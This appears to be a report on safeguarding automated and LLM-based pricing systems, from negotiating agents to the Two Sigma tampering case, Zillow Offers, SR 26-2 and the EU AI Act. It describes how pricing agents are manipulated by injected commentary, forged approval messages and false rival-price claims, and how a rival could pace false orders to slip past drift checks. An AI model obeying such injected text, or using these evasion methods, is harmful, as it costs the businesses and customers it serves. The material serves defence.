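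False market commentary can manipulate a pricing model even if it contains no request. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated competing sellers that used language models to set prices, and added one sentence of commentary to one seller's data. The sentence described a stagnating market with weakening demand, although demand had not changed and the model already had the correct figures. With Gemma-9B, the sellers' average profit fell so far that they must have been selling below cost. Larger models were not consistently safer.

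A company may not notice that its agent negotiates badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. One agent sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 when it ran on the larger model Opus 4.5, and for $38 when it ran on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

Developers have since released newer versions of all the commercial models in these studies, so the exact figures are out of date. The results for open models stay relevant for longer, because a company can keep running an old one to save money.

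### Separating the proposal from the authority

The main remedy is to let the model propose a price while ordinary code decides whether the shop may charge it. The code holds the floor price, the largest discount the model can grant alone and the rule for when a person must approve a price. Even if a customer persuades the model, the model cannot change these limits.

For example, the shop's code could accept any quote from 27 to 30, send quotes of at least 22 but below 27 to a manager, and refuse anything lower. If a customer's fake message from head office leads the model to propose a price of 1, the code rejects it. If all 40 daily customers talk the model down to 27, and the lower price attracts no new customers, the shop earns 680 a day instead of 800. The owner can calculate this loss in advance without knowing how easily customers can persuade the model.

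A rule in the model's instructions offers no such guarantee. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark in which customers try to profit from service agents, includes a shop agent told not to create discounts. That instruction is just text the model reads alongside the customer's arguments. Seymour's ban on margins below 50% was also just a message to Claudius. Written rules can still help. When Wang and colleagues turned successful attacks into short rules for the target model, most of those attacks then failed. But an opponent could search for new attacks that get around the rules, whereas code that refused any share below 30 would have prevented every loss in the table.

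Approval has to come through a channel that customers cannot write to, such as a manager's own login. The forged minutes would then have had no effect on prices. A second model is a poor substitute if it reads the same documents or relies on the first model's account of them.

The limits must also cover refunds, credits and gifts, or customers will ask for those instead. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests this with a simulated customer who has a genuine item to return but wants the refund as a gift card sent to a new email address. When the agent finds no authorisation, the customer suggests that the agent's records are out of date. A matching test uses an honest customer with the same order, so an agent can't do well by refusing everybody. Code could block the dishonest request by allowing refunds only to a payment method or gift card already on the account.

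A price within these limits can still be a bad one. Lee and Park tested a defence of written rules plus code that kept prices above cost, within a fixed range and within 15% of the previous price. Considerable distortion remained, because a seller can charge far too little without going below cost. Deleting the commentary before the model read it removed the distortion completely. Deletion was easy in the experiment because each comment had a known label, but the result suggests giving the model only the text it needs.

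### Does this defeat the purpose of a language model?

A company may have chosen a language model because the model can respond to an unusual customer or a good argument. If code fixes the price, the company seems to be paying a lot for a model that does little more than write polite messages.

The best evidence for this objection comes from a system that takes the separation to its limit. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, let a formula set every offer that a freight broker makes to a haulier. A language model may only put the offers into words. With a minimum rate m, a target rate g and ten rounds, the offer in round t is

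offer = m + (t / 10)^(s / 3) × (g − m)

where s is the percentage by which the target exceeds the minimum. If the minimum is $2,000 and the target $2,060, s is 3 and the offer rises by $6 a round. If the target is $2,150, s is 7.5 and the broker has raised its offer by only $27 after five rounds, because it has more to gain by holding out. A further rule prevents the broker from lowering an offer when the target changes. The haulier's arguments have no effect on any of this.

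In simulations against rule-based hauliers, a language model that set its own offers reached agreement with 33% of the most stubborn ones, compared with 4% for the formula. With hauliers who opened with an extreme demand and then barely moved, the rates were 61% for the model and 24% for the formula. The objection is therefore right about difficult counterparties.

Across all types of haulier, however, the formula reached agreement in 64% of negotiations and the free model in 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. In successful negotiations, the formula kept 69% of the gap between the highest and lowest acceptable rates, compared with 64% for the free model. If failed negotiations count as zero, both kept about 44% to 45% on average. The free model is better if a failed deal is very costly, for instance because a load goes undelivered. The free model went back on its own offers an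 average of 2.6 times per negotiation, though nobody had told it not to.

Most companies don't need such a strict design. The shop's model can still choose any price from 27 to 30, suggest a cheaper product or refer an unusual offer to the manager. If the manager approves nearly all of its proposals at 25, the shop can let the model go down to 25 without approval. Even the strict design has one weakness, because some component has to read the haulier's message and extract the rate. If a language model does this, the code should ask the haulier to confirm the figure before it closes the deal.

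### A hard case: the invented rival offer

A customer might falsely tell a shop's model that a competitor sells the same product for 24. The message isn't prompt injection, because it contains no instruction. Human sellers hear the same claim every day, and an honest customer might write the same words.

Models do not necessarily lose money when they are told such lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods. When only one side was given both sides' price limits, that side often made misleading claims about its own limit, and the other side tended to partly believe them. Yet with every model, the side without this information got the better deal, because it opened with bolder offers and conceded less. A lie about a rival's price may work better than a lie about one's own limit, since it gives the seller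 a specific figure to match.

Suppose the shop can't check the claim. If it matches the price, it earns 14 on the sale. If it refuses, it earns 20 from a customer who was lying and nothing from one who was telling the truth. Matching earns more on average if more than 30% of such claims are true. But once customers learn that the claim works, more of them will make it falsely, and the share of true claims will fall.

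This happens faster with a model than with a human seller. A person who hears the same story twenty times in a day becomes suspicious, but a model that handles each conversation separately can't detect the repetition. One customer can also publish a message that worked, and thousands can copy it. The code should therefore count price matches across all conversations and stop granting them automatically above a daily limit.

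It is safer still to match only competitors whose prices the shop collects itself. When a customer claims to have seen a lower price, the code looks up the competitor's price and the shop matches that. If the customer sends a link, the page may be fake or contain planted instructions, so a model that can grant discounts should not read it. Some customers will have found a real bargain at a seller the shop does not track, and the shop will lose those sales unless a manager checks the claims.

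## Unauthorised changes to a model by staff

Model tampering means deliberately changing a finished model without its owner's approval. Tampering does not alter the training data or live inputs, so a company can check all its data and find nothing wrong. An employee can copy a model with read permission alone, but normally needs write permission to tamper with it.

Suppose an employee of the shop from the earlier examples earns a bonus that depends on revenue. The employee changes the unit cost in the pricing model from 10 to 0, so the system charges 25, the price that maximises revenue, and the shop's profit falls by 50 a day. Retraining won't correct this, because the system estimates the demand parameters, 100 and 2, from sales but takes the unit cost as given.

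The shop can detect the change by giving the running model and a stored copy of the approved one the same inputs. The approved copy sets a price of 30 and the running model sets 25, so somebody must have changed the running model. If false bookings had caused the wrong price, both models would have set the same price. The comparison also detects accidental changes, which can do just as much damage.

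### An open database at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades on forecasts from computer models. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) put its assets at $60 billion and its staff at around 2,000. In January 2025 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued an order explaining how one of the firm's modellers had been able to alter models already being used to trade clients' money.

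According to the order, Two Sigma kept the code of its models in a protected file but stored very large sets of parameters in a separate database that many employees could overwrite. An employee could therefore alter a model's forecasts without changing its code.

Staff had recognised the danger by March 2019, but the firm took four years to deal with it, according to ThinkAdvisor, a news site for financial advisers. The deliberate changes began in November 2021 and continued until August 2023. In May 2022, somebody accidentally overwrote parameters in the database. If the firm had then compared every stored parameter with its approved value, it could have found the deliberate changes already made.

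Two Sigma required a written request, or ticket, for changes. The modeller made some changes without one. For others, he submitted tickets knowing that they "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned", according to the SEC, as quoted in Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Nobody checked whether the changes recorded in the tickets made sense.

### What the altered parameters did

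The parameters in question were decorrelation parameters, which stop models from duplicating one another. If two models have found the same pattern, the firm should act on it once. A simplified version for two models, A and B, looks like this:

B's contribution = B's forecast − d × A's forecast

Here d is the decorrelation parameter. Suppose both models predict, for the same reason, that a share will rise by 12 cents, and the firm buys 500 shares for each cent of the combined forecast. If d is 1, model B contributes nothing, so the combined forecast is 12 cents and the firm buys 6,000 shares. If somebody sets d to 0, the combined forecast is 24 cents and the firm buys 12,000 shares.

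If purchases raise the price as in the earlier trading example, buying 6,000 shares earns a profit of $360. Buying 12,000 raises the price by the full 12 cents and leaves no profit.

The same change can also make an order too small. If a third model predicts a fall of 30 cents, the combined forecast should be a fall of 18 cents, and the firm should sell 9,000 shares. With A's prediction counted twice, the forecast is a fall of 6 cents, and the firm sells 3,000 shares.

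The modeller set many of these parameters to zero. The changes affected fourteen models, and Two Sigma traded more of some securities and less of others than it had intended. Some funds and client accounts made over $400 million more than they would have with the approved models, and others made about $165 million less, though a fund in the second group may still have made a profit.

According to Zuckerman and Chung, executives noticed the changes in the summer of 2023 because some models' forecasts had become more closely correlated than expected. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that the firm itself had violated the antifraud provisions of the law on investment advisers. In a statement republished by Mondo Visione, the SEC's acting enforcement director, Sanjay Wadhwa, criticised the firm for "doing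 nothing for years".

### The charges against Jian Wu

In September 2025, federal prosecutors charged Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu secretly changed his models' parameters after getting them approved. Prosecutors also say that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm discovered what he had done.

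The SEC sued Wu on the same day. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) says Wu told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, when they had come to copy those of other models. The simplified example shows how this could raise someone's pay. Model B contributes nothing when d is 1, so its author has little to take credit for, but B appears to have predicted the whole rise when d is 0.

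Wu gave his account in a court petition in December 2023, almost two years before the charges. According to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, he said that researchers and engineers regularly changed their models without approval to fix technical problems, update data or improve efficiency, and that no formal policy required approval. He also said that other staff decided whether to use his models and how much weight to give them. He blamed any losses on "abysmally weak controls", which he traced to a feud between the firm's two founders. Two Sigma called his planned defamation claim frivolous.

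The SEC's order supports Wu's point that the controls were weak, but it is less clear that this excuses him. The staff who weighted the models could choose sensible weights only if they knew which forecasts were independent. Two bets of equal size carry about 1.4 times the risk of one if they are independent, and twice the risk if they are identical. The tickets can support either side, since Wu used the existing procedure but, according to the SEC, counted on nobody reading the tickets. If prosecutors can prove the alleged cover-up, it would be the hardest part to explain as routine maintenance.

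Wu's petition ended in 2024, and prosecutors want to seize his Manhattan apartment, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of an arrest, plea or trial. In October 2026 the firm was considering selling a minority stake to resolve the founders' dispute, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders’ governance dispute*.

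### Does it matter that the changes made money?

Two Sigma initially estimated gains of $450 million and losses of $170 million. Levine (2023), in *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator*, pointed out that the gains were larger. By the SEC's figures, the funds were at least $235 million better off overall. It seems odd to call a model compromised if it earned more than the approved version would have.

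One problem with this argument is that profit also depends on luck. The table shows the firm's profit under three possible outcomes for the share discussed earlier, which models A and B forecast will rise by 12 cents.

| Actual rise | Approved order: 6,000 shares | Altered order: 12,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 24 cents | $1,080 | $1,440 |
| 12 cents | $360 | $0 |
| None | −$360 | −$1,440 |

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the approved order earns $360 on average and the altered order averages zero. The altered order's worst loss is also four times as large. But if the share rises by 24 cents, the altered order looks like an improvement. Two Sigma's gains could have come from this kind of luck, or the altered models could have been better. We can't tell which from the totals alone, because the funds went through this period only once and many of their bets were probably related.

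Adding up the gains and losses also makes less sense because the funds had different investors. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the gains came in funds where employees invest alongside outsiders, and that clients bore most of the losses, though some clients gained too. Clients whose accounts fell short received nothing from other funds' gains and were compensated only because Two Sigma paid. The repayment and penalties cost the firm $255 million, while the gains went to investors in the funds that did well, who had also taken risks that nobody had told them about.

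The better test is whether the running model was the one the firm had approved. Even this was disputed at Two Sigma. A person close to the events told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had changed only the models' calibration, not the models themselves. This distinction matters little in practice, since setting a parameter to zero can double an order just as a new line of code can. Aaron Brown, an experienced quantitative analyst with no connection to the case, told Zuckerman and Chung that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

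By this test, even a good change can compromise a model. Suppose the shop's supplier cuts the unit cost from 10 to 8, and an engineer corrects the figure without asking anyone. The price falls from 30 to 29, and the shop earns 882 a day instead of 880. The owner still doesn't know which model is running, and the next engineer's correction may be wrong. The shop should review the change, approve it and stop engineers from making such changes alone. Treating the engineer like someone who had deceived the shop for a bonus would be unreasonable.

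Wu's claim that unapproved changes were common complicates the test. If it is true, other models at Two Sigma may also have differed from their approved versions, and an employee could fairly ask why only one person's changes counted as misconduct. The prosecution's case is therefore stronger if it rests on deception rather than on a missed approval.

### Controls that follow from the failures

Two Sigma protected the code but left some of the parameters open to change. A company needs one record of approved versions that covers everything affecting the output, including parameters, limits and settings. The record should include configuration files that business users can edit, like PepsiCo's, as well as the forecasting model. Each approved change should create a new version and keep the old one. The company can then rerun past days with the approved parameters and work out what each customer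 lost.

The running system also has to use what is in the record, and a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can be used to check this. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A simple total of all the parameters would be a much weaker check, because an employee who lowered the unit cost by 10 could raise an unused setting by 10 to keep the total the same.

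When the pricing system starts, it calculates the fingerprint of each file it loads and compares it with the approved one. If they differ, the system rejects the file and loads the last approved version. It should repeat the check whenever it reloads parameters, since it may run for weeks without restarting. The people who build the models must not be able to edit the list of approved fingerprints, or they could approve their own changes. Saving the same numbers in a different order changes the fingerprint, which can cause false alarms. The check also can't detect a parameter that was approved but badly chosen.

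A second person should have to approve any change before it takes effect. Two Sigma's tickets show how this approval can become a formality. The reviewer needs to see the old and new values, and how the change would affect recent forecasts and orders. Changing a parameter from 1 to 0 might look harmless, but a reviewer would easily notice that it doubled an order. The reviewer should not receive a bonus tied to the model's results or report to the person requesting the change.

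If a second person must review every change to a model, and modellers make 200 changes a week that each take 15 minutes to review, the firm needs 50 hours of reviewing a week. Tired reviewers will start approving everything. The firm could agree limits for routine updates in advance, then automatically approve and record any update within them. In an emergency, one person should be able to restore an earlier approved version alone, because somebody has already reviewed it. Two colleagues who conspire could still get an unauthorised change through.

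Alerts are meant to catch changes that get past the other controls. The strictest check runs the approved version of a model alongside the live one on the same inputs and reports any difference beyond rounding. It could have caught the first change at Two Sigma in November 2021, whereas the unusual correlations went unnoticed until the summer of 2023. Correlation is still worth monitoring because it can expose a duplicate model that was properly approved. The alerts should go to someone other than the model's author, who must not be able to delete them or alter the log.

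Staff pay should depend on what a model adds to the firm's other models. In the example with d at 0, model B looks as good as model A if the firm judges each one alone. But the firm would earn $360 without B and earns nothing with it, so B's contribution is a loss of $360. The firm should calculate this contribution using the approved parameters, so that nobody can earn a bonus through a change the firm didn't know about.

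An unusually large bonus is a reason to check whether the recipient has changed a model without approval. Wu said that Two Sigma paid him $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022. Before paying such a bonus, a firm could compare the fingerprints of that person's models with the approved ones, which would take minutes. It could also spread the payment over several years. If Two Sigma had done so, it might have been able to withhold most of the money, because it discovered the changes within a year of the end of 2022.

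## Checks before a model or its data may affect prices

A fingerprint can prove that the running model is the one the company approved, but the approved model or its data can still be wrong. Companies therefore check incoming data and test each new model before it sets prices for everyone.

Google engineers wrote two influential early papers on such checks. *The ML Test Score* (2017) lists 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team's overall score is the lowest of its four group scores, so a team with full marks for data but no monitoring scores zero. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) describes automatic checks on the data.

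Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes checks the company introduced in the first half of 2025 on a platform that makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. Uber also gives each family of models a safety score, based partly on how many models its teams have recently evaluated and how many they monitor. The score shows whether the checks ran, but a check with a badly chosen threshold adds as much to it as a check with a good threshold.

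### Origin and format

A provenance check establishes who supplied a file and whether anyone changed it on the way. The supplier signs each file with a secret key, and the company rejects any file whose signature doesn't match. A format check compares each record with a schema, a list of the expected columns, data types and permitted values. The shop from the earlier examples might require every price to be between 5 and 60, and reject a whole file if more than 1% of its records have no price.

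These checks catch files from unknown sources, prices in the wrong currency and columns in the wrong order. Uber also requires its teams to mark missing values as missing instead of filling in a placeholder number. Suppose the shop's system records a lost day of sales as zero. At a price of 30, that day implies a demand figure of 60 instead of 100. The ten-day average falls to 96, and the shop charges 29 instead of 30. It loses only 2 a day, so nobody is likely to notice.

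A dishonest supplier can pass both checks by signing a false but correctly formatted file with its own key. The signature proves who sent the figures, which may help in a lawsuit, but not that they are true. False orders placed through the shop's own website also have the correct format.

### Comparison with past data

The next check compares new data with older data. Uber records the averages, percentiles and share of missing values in the training data, then looks for departures from them in live data. For data that fall into categories, Google's 2019 paper uses a simple measure:

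distance = largest change in any category's share

A limit on this distance flags only changes large enough to matter to the company, whereas a conventional significance test on millions of records would also flag far smaller ones.

Suppose accounts less than a month old normally place 4 of the shop's 40 daily orders (10%), and the shop flags any change of 10 percentage points or more. If a rival adds 24 false orders from new accounts, the share rises to 28 of 64 (44%), and the shop gets an alarm on the first day.

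A patient rival could start with two false orders a day and add two more each week. If the shop compares each week only with the one before, the share never rises by more than about 4 points at a time, and after twelve weeks all 24 false orders are in place. A second comparison, with a fixed period such as the same month last year, would raise an alarm in the third week. The rival could avoid that alarm too by stopping at four false orders a day, but this would raise the shop's price only to 31 and cost the shop 2 a day instead of 72. The check doesn't stop this rival, but it makes the attack hardly worth the effort. A rival who lets the accounts age for a month before using them would defeat this check completely.

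The shop should make the comparison separately for each product, because false orders for one product are hard to notice in the total. But a daily check that wrongly flags 1% of products would give a retailer with 600,000 products, like Zalando, 6,000 false alarms a day. The retailer could leave the flagged prices unchanged for a day, ask staff to examine only the flagged products with the most revenue, and use methods such as TRIM or SafeTime to search for the false records.

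### Tests on later periods

An out-of-time test trains a model on data up to a certain date and measures its error on later data. Choosing the test days at random makes the error look too small, because the training data then include the days on either side. Suppose house prices rise by 1% a month. In a random test, a model can estimate a June price from other June sales with almost no error. In use, it has only past sales, so if it repeats the latest price, its estimate is about 1% too low after one month and 6% after six. The gap between the training and test data should therefore match how far ahead the company needs to forecast.

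The shop might reject a new model if its error over the latest eight weeks is more than 5% above the current model's. This would catch a model that has memorised old patterns or become inaccurate because of drift. A single test period may be unusually calm, so the shop should repeat the test over several periods, including some when demand changed direction.

This test can favor the wrong model if a rival placed 24 false orders a day during both the training and the test period. At a price of 30, the records show 64 sales a day, but only 40 are real. A model trained on these records predicts 64 and appears perfect, while an accurate model predicts 40 and fails. The shop can avoid this by testing only on orders that customers have paid for and kept.

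### Running silently beside the old model

In silent running, or shadow deployment, the new model receives the same live inputs as the current one, but the company records the new model's outputs without using them. SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment*, a guide for software engineers, recommends this for every machine-learning application in production. In 2025 Uber used shadow deployment for more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning and planned to extend it to all of them.

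The shop might hold back a new model if more than 1% of its prices differ from the current model's by over 10%, or if any price is below cost. This check catches faults that don't show up in stored data, such as a live feed that sends prices in cents when the training data were in dollars.

Silent running can't show how customers would react to the new model's prices. If the new model proposes 36 while the shop still charges 30, the shop sells 40 units and doesn't learn that it would have sold only 28 at the higher price. For pricing, an experiment that measures business results, such as the share of customers who buy, is often a better test, and Uber accepts a team's own experiment of this kind in place of silent running. Silent running can also miss attacks, because a false live input distorts both models' outputs in the same way and a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

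### Staged release

In a staged release, a new model makes a small share of decisions at first, perhaps 1%, then 10%, and finally all of them. Uber automatically returns to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits. It also monitors the quality of predictions. A wrong price may not affect error rates, response times or processor use, so a pricing system also needs limits based on sales and profit.

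Suppose half of the shop's customers see the mistaken price of 36 and the other half see 30. On average, the shop would earn 364 a day from the first group and 400 from the second. Because daily sales vary by chance, this difference would take about 54 days to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Comparing sales with the forecast would reveal the mistake much sooner. The model predicts 26 sales a day to the first group, but the shop makes 14. Chance would rarely produce such a large shortfall, even on the first day. Some customers would object to seeing different prices for the same product, so the shop might divide the test by region instead.

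Frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms, because each one is another chance to be misled. Uber found that an early version of its monitoring had a false alarm rate of just over 30% because it treated several visits by the same person as independent evidence. A corrected version reduced the rate to 5%. In another account of its rollouts, Uber says that its test raises an alarm only if the two groups being compared differ by more than a chosen threshold, and that the test allows continuous monitoring without extra false alarms.

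An attacker who knows about a staged release can wait until the new model serves everyone before placing false orders. Mistakes that take months to appear can also get through, as Zillow's house-buying business showed.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It paid owners cash, renovated the houses and tried to resell them at a small profit. To decide what to offer, it had to forecast what each house would sell for three to six months later. Zillow's managers wanted the average result to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even, and they had tested the plan on historical data.

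Zillow's result was 5.76 points above break-even in the second quarter of 2021. By November, the company expected it to be 5 to 7 points below break-even in the fourth quarter (Zillow, 2021). Tests on historical data could not prepare the company for price swings larger than any in that data.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down about $304 million on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy. It closed its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

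#### Model, overrides or pace?

Shareholders sued two weeks later and put more blame on the people who had overridden the model. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) summarised their allegations when it let them sue as a group. Zillow had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021, so it started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy houses faster. Purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter, which Zillow publicly credited to better models and strong demand. Zillow also ordered less renovation work and paid contractors less. Many contractors turned down jobs, and Zillow built up a backlog of houses it couldn't sell.

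In its petition to the Supreme Court, Zillow gives a different reason for the adjustments: house prices had been rising so fast that its offers risked being too low. When the rise slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, the earlier adjustments proved too large, and Zillow paid more than it could later recover. Both sides accept that Zillow adjusted its pricing, but they disagree about whether it did so to follow the market or to buy more houses, and whether it misled investors. According to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026), Zillow argued that it had claimed only "progress" on its pricing models and that press and analyst reports had already disclosed its forecasting difficulties.

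The profit in the second quarter of 2021 supports Zillow's view that its earlier offers had been low. But an adjustment of up to 7% was more than three times the 2-point tolerance, so it needed as much testing as the model did. The shareholders put the total write-down at up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 houses, or about $32,000 each. A 7% increase on a $400,000 house is $28,000, which is close enough to suggest that overrides contributed to the write-down. However, 7% was the maximum adjustment, and the average may have been much smaller.

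Zillow's fast pace of buying made the loss larger. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. It was adding thousands of houses before it knew what its recent purchases would sell for. If it had bought half as many at the same prices, it would have lost roughly half as much on them. The forecasts, the overrides and the pace probably all contributed, but the public figures don't show how much of the loss each caused.

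A trial might have produced better evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' lawsuit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

#### Drift and adverse selection

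The cooling market was a case of drift. A company that buys houses also faces adverse selection. Sellers mainly accept offers that are too high, so the company can lose money even when the market is stable and its model is right on average.

Suppose a company makes offers on ten houses, each worth $400,000. The offers run from $355,000 to $445,000 in steps of $10,000, so the average offer equals the houses' true value. If the owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that value, the company buys five houses for an average of $425,000. The table compares this with drift, in which the houses' value falls to $380,000 while the model keeps making the same offers.

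| | Accepted offers | Refused offers | Average error of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection only | 5, on average $25,000 too high | 5, on average $25,000 too low | 0 |
| Drift as well | 7, on average $35,000 too high | 3, on average $15,000 too low | $20,000 too high |

The company overpays under both adverse selection and drift, so it can't identify the cause from its own purchases alone. It also needs the sale prices of the houses it made offers on but didn't buy, which are often public. An average error near zero across all offers suggests adverse selection, while a large one suggests drift.

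Retraining on recent sales corrects drift but not adverse selection, and raising offers makes adverse selection worse. If managers raise every offer in the first row by $20,000, or 5% of the house's value, the company buys seven houses instead of five and overpays by a total of $245,000 instead of $125,000. Lower offers reduce the loss, but owners who know the exact value and care only about money will never sell at a price that leaves the buyer a profit. The company can make money only if owners accept less for a quick sale or misjudge what their house is worth, or if prices rise before it resells.

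Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. This fits adverse selection but doesn't prove it, because many owners may have wanted a better price than any company would pay. An out-of-time test on all house sales would miss adverse selection because it measures the average error across all those sales. A staged release would reveal it, but only after the first houses had been resold. At its target of 5,000 purchases a month, Zillow could have bought 15,000 to 30,000 houses while it waited three to six months for the results. A staged release therefore needs a cap on unsold houses as well as on the share of decisions the system makes.

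### Independent validation under SR 26-2

Managers under pressure to buy more houses are poorly placed to judge whether a 7% increase is safe. US bank regulators recommend independent review for this reason. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve SR 26-2). The new guidance is written for banks, so it would not have covered Zillow Offers, but its main ideas apply to any pricing system.

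Under the guidance, how much a bank checks a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, measured for instance by the value of the loans it prices. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models used to manage financial risk count as riskier than most. Material models warrant rigorous testing, but a bank may only need to list and monitor the rest. The bank should also consider its models together, since several may depend on the same data or assumption.

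Effective challenge means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. An expert whose warnings managers can ignore provides little effective challenge, and a reviewer who approves every request without reading it, as allegedly happened at Two Sigma, provides none.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what actually happened. The guidance also recommends it for human judgement when a model relies heavily on that judgement. Suppose an algorithm values a house at $400,000, a manager raises the offer to $420,000 and the house resells for $405,000. The algorithm's estimate was $5,000 too low, but raising the offer made it $15,000 too high. A company that recorded all three figures for every house could work out how much its overrides cost.

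The same principles apply to models that a bank buys from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank should learn how the model works and what data the vendor used to develop it, then monitor its accuracy. It could run several thousand past cases through the model and compare the outputs with the known outcomes. The vendor might mistake this test for model extraction, so the contract should permit the test.

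#### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, unlike the market access rules for stockbrokers, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because bank examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as law. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it does not cover a pricing formula in a spreadsheet, although a typing error there could be as expensive as an error in a model.

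The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional model that sets loan rates but not a language model that negotiates them. Each bank is left to decide, through its own risk management, what controls the excluded systems need. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

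The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems, and warns that when several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input.

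The agencies' reason is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, which might be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker reason to leave out effective challenge and outcomes analysis, since neither depends on how a model works. A bank can compare the rates a language model negotiated with the losses on those loans, as it would for any other model. Banks can apply these principles voluntarily, but the banks that most need to are probably the least likely to do so.

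### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will impose binding requirements on some pricing systems. According to *Article 15*, the European Commission's summary of the provision, high-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life, and their instructions for use must state how accurate they are.

Paragraph 5 of the article covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties". Where appropriate, a system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality, which would include model extraction. An employee with legitimate access may not count as an unauthorised third party, but the general requirements for accuracy and robustness would still apply.

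Few pricing systems count as high-risk under the Act. Its list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI that sets car insurance premiums, shop discounts or offers on houses. The leasing industry association Leaseurope notes that AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is also high-risk. A credit score that helps set a person's loan interest rate could therefore be covered, but systems that price loans to companies generally aren't.

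These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used for insurance pricing, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that by 21 October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Until they appear, a life insurer has to decide for itself which protections against poisoning and extraction are "appropriate", and a regulator may later disagree.

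## Limiting the loss when a wrong price or forecast goes live

No set of checks catches every mistake, so a company also has to limit what a wrong price costs once customers can see it. The cost depends on three quantities:

loss = loss per transaction × transactions per minute × minutes until stopped

Suppose a retailer sells 40 units a minute of a product at 30, and an error cuts the price to 10. The retailer loses 20 on each sale, or 36,000 if it takes 45 minutes to stop the sales. A price floor of 25 would reduce the loss per sale to 5 and the total to 9,000. Stopping the sales after 3 minutes, without a price floor, would reduce the total to 2,400. With both controls, the retailer would lose 600, because the two reductions multiply.

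The quantities also affect one another. A price of 10 might attract enough bargain hunters to push sales to 400 a minute, while a price of 25 would attract far fewer. A price bound therefore tends to limit the number of bad sales as well as the loss on each.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, according to the SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

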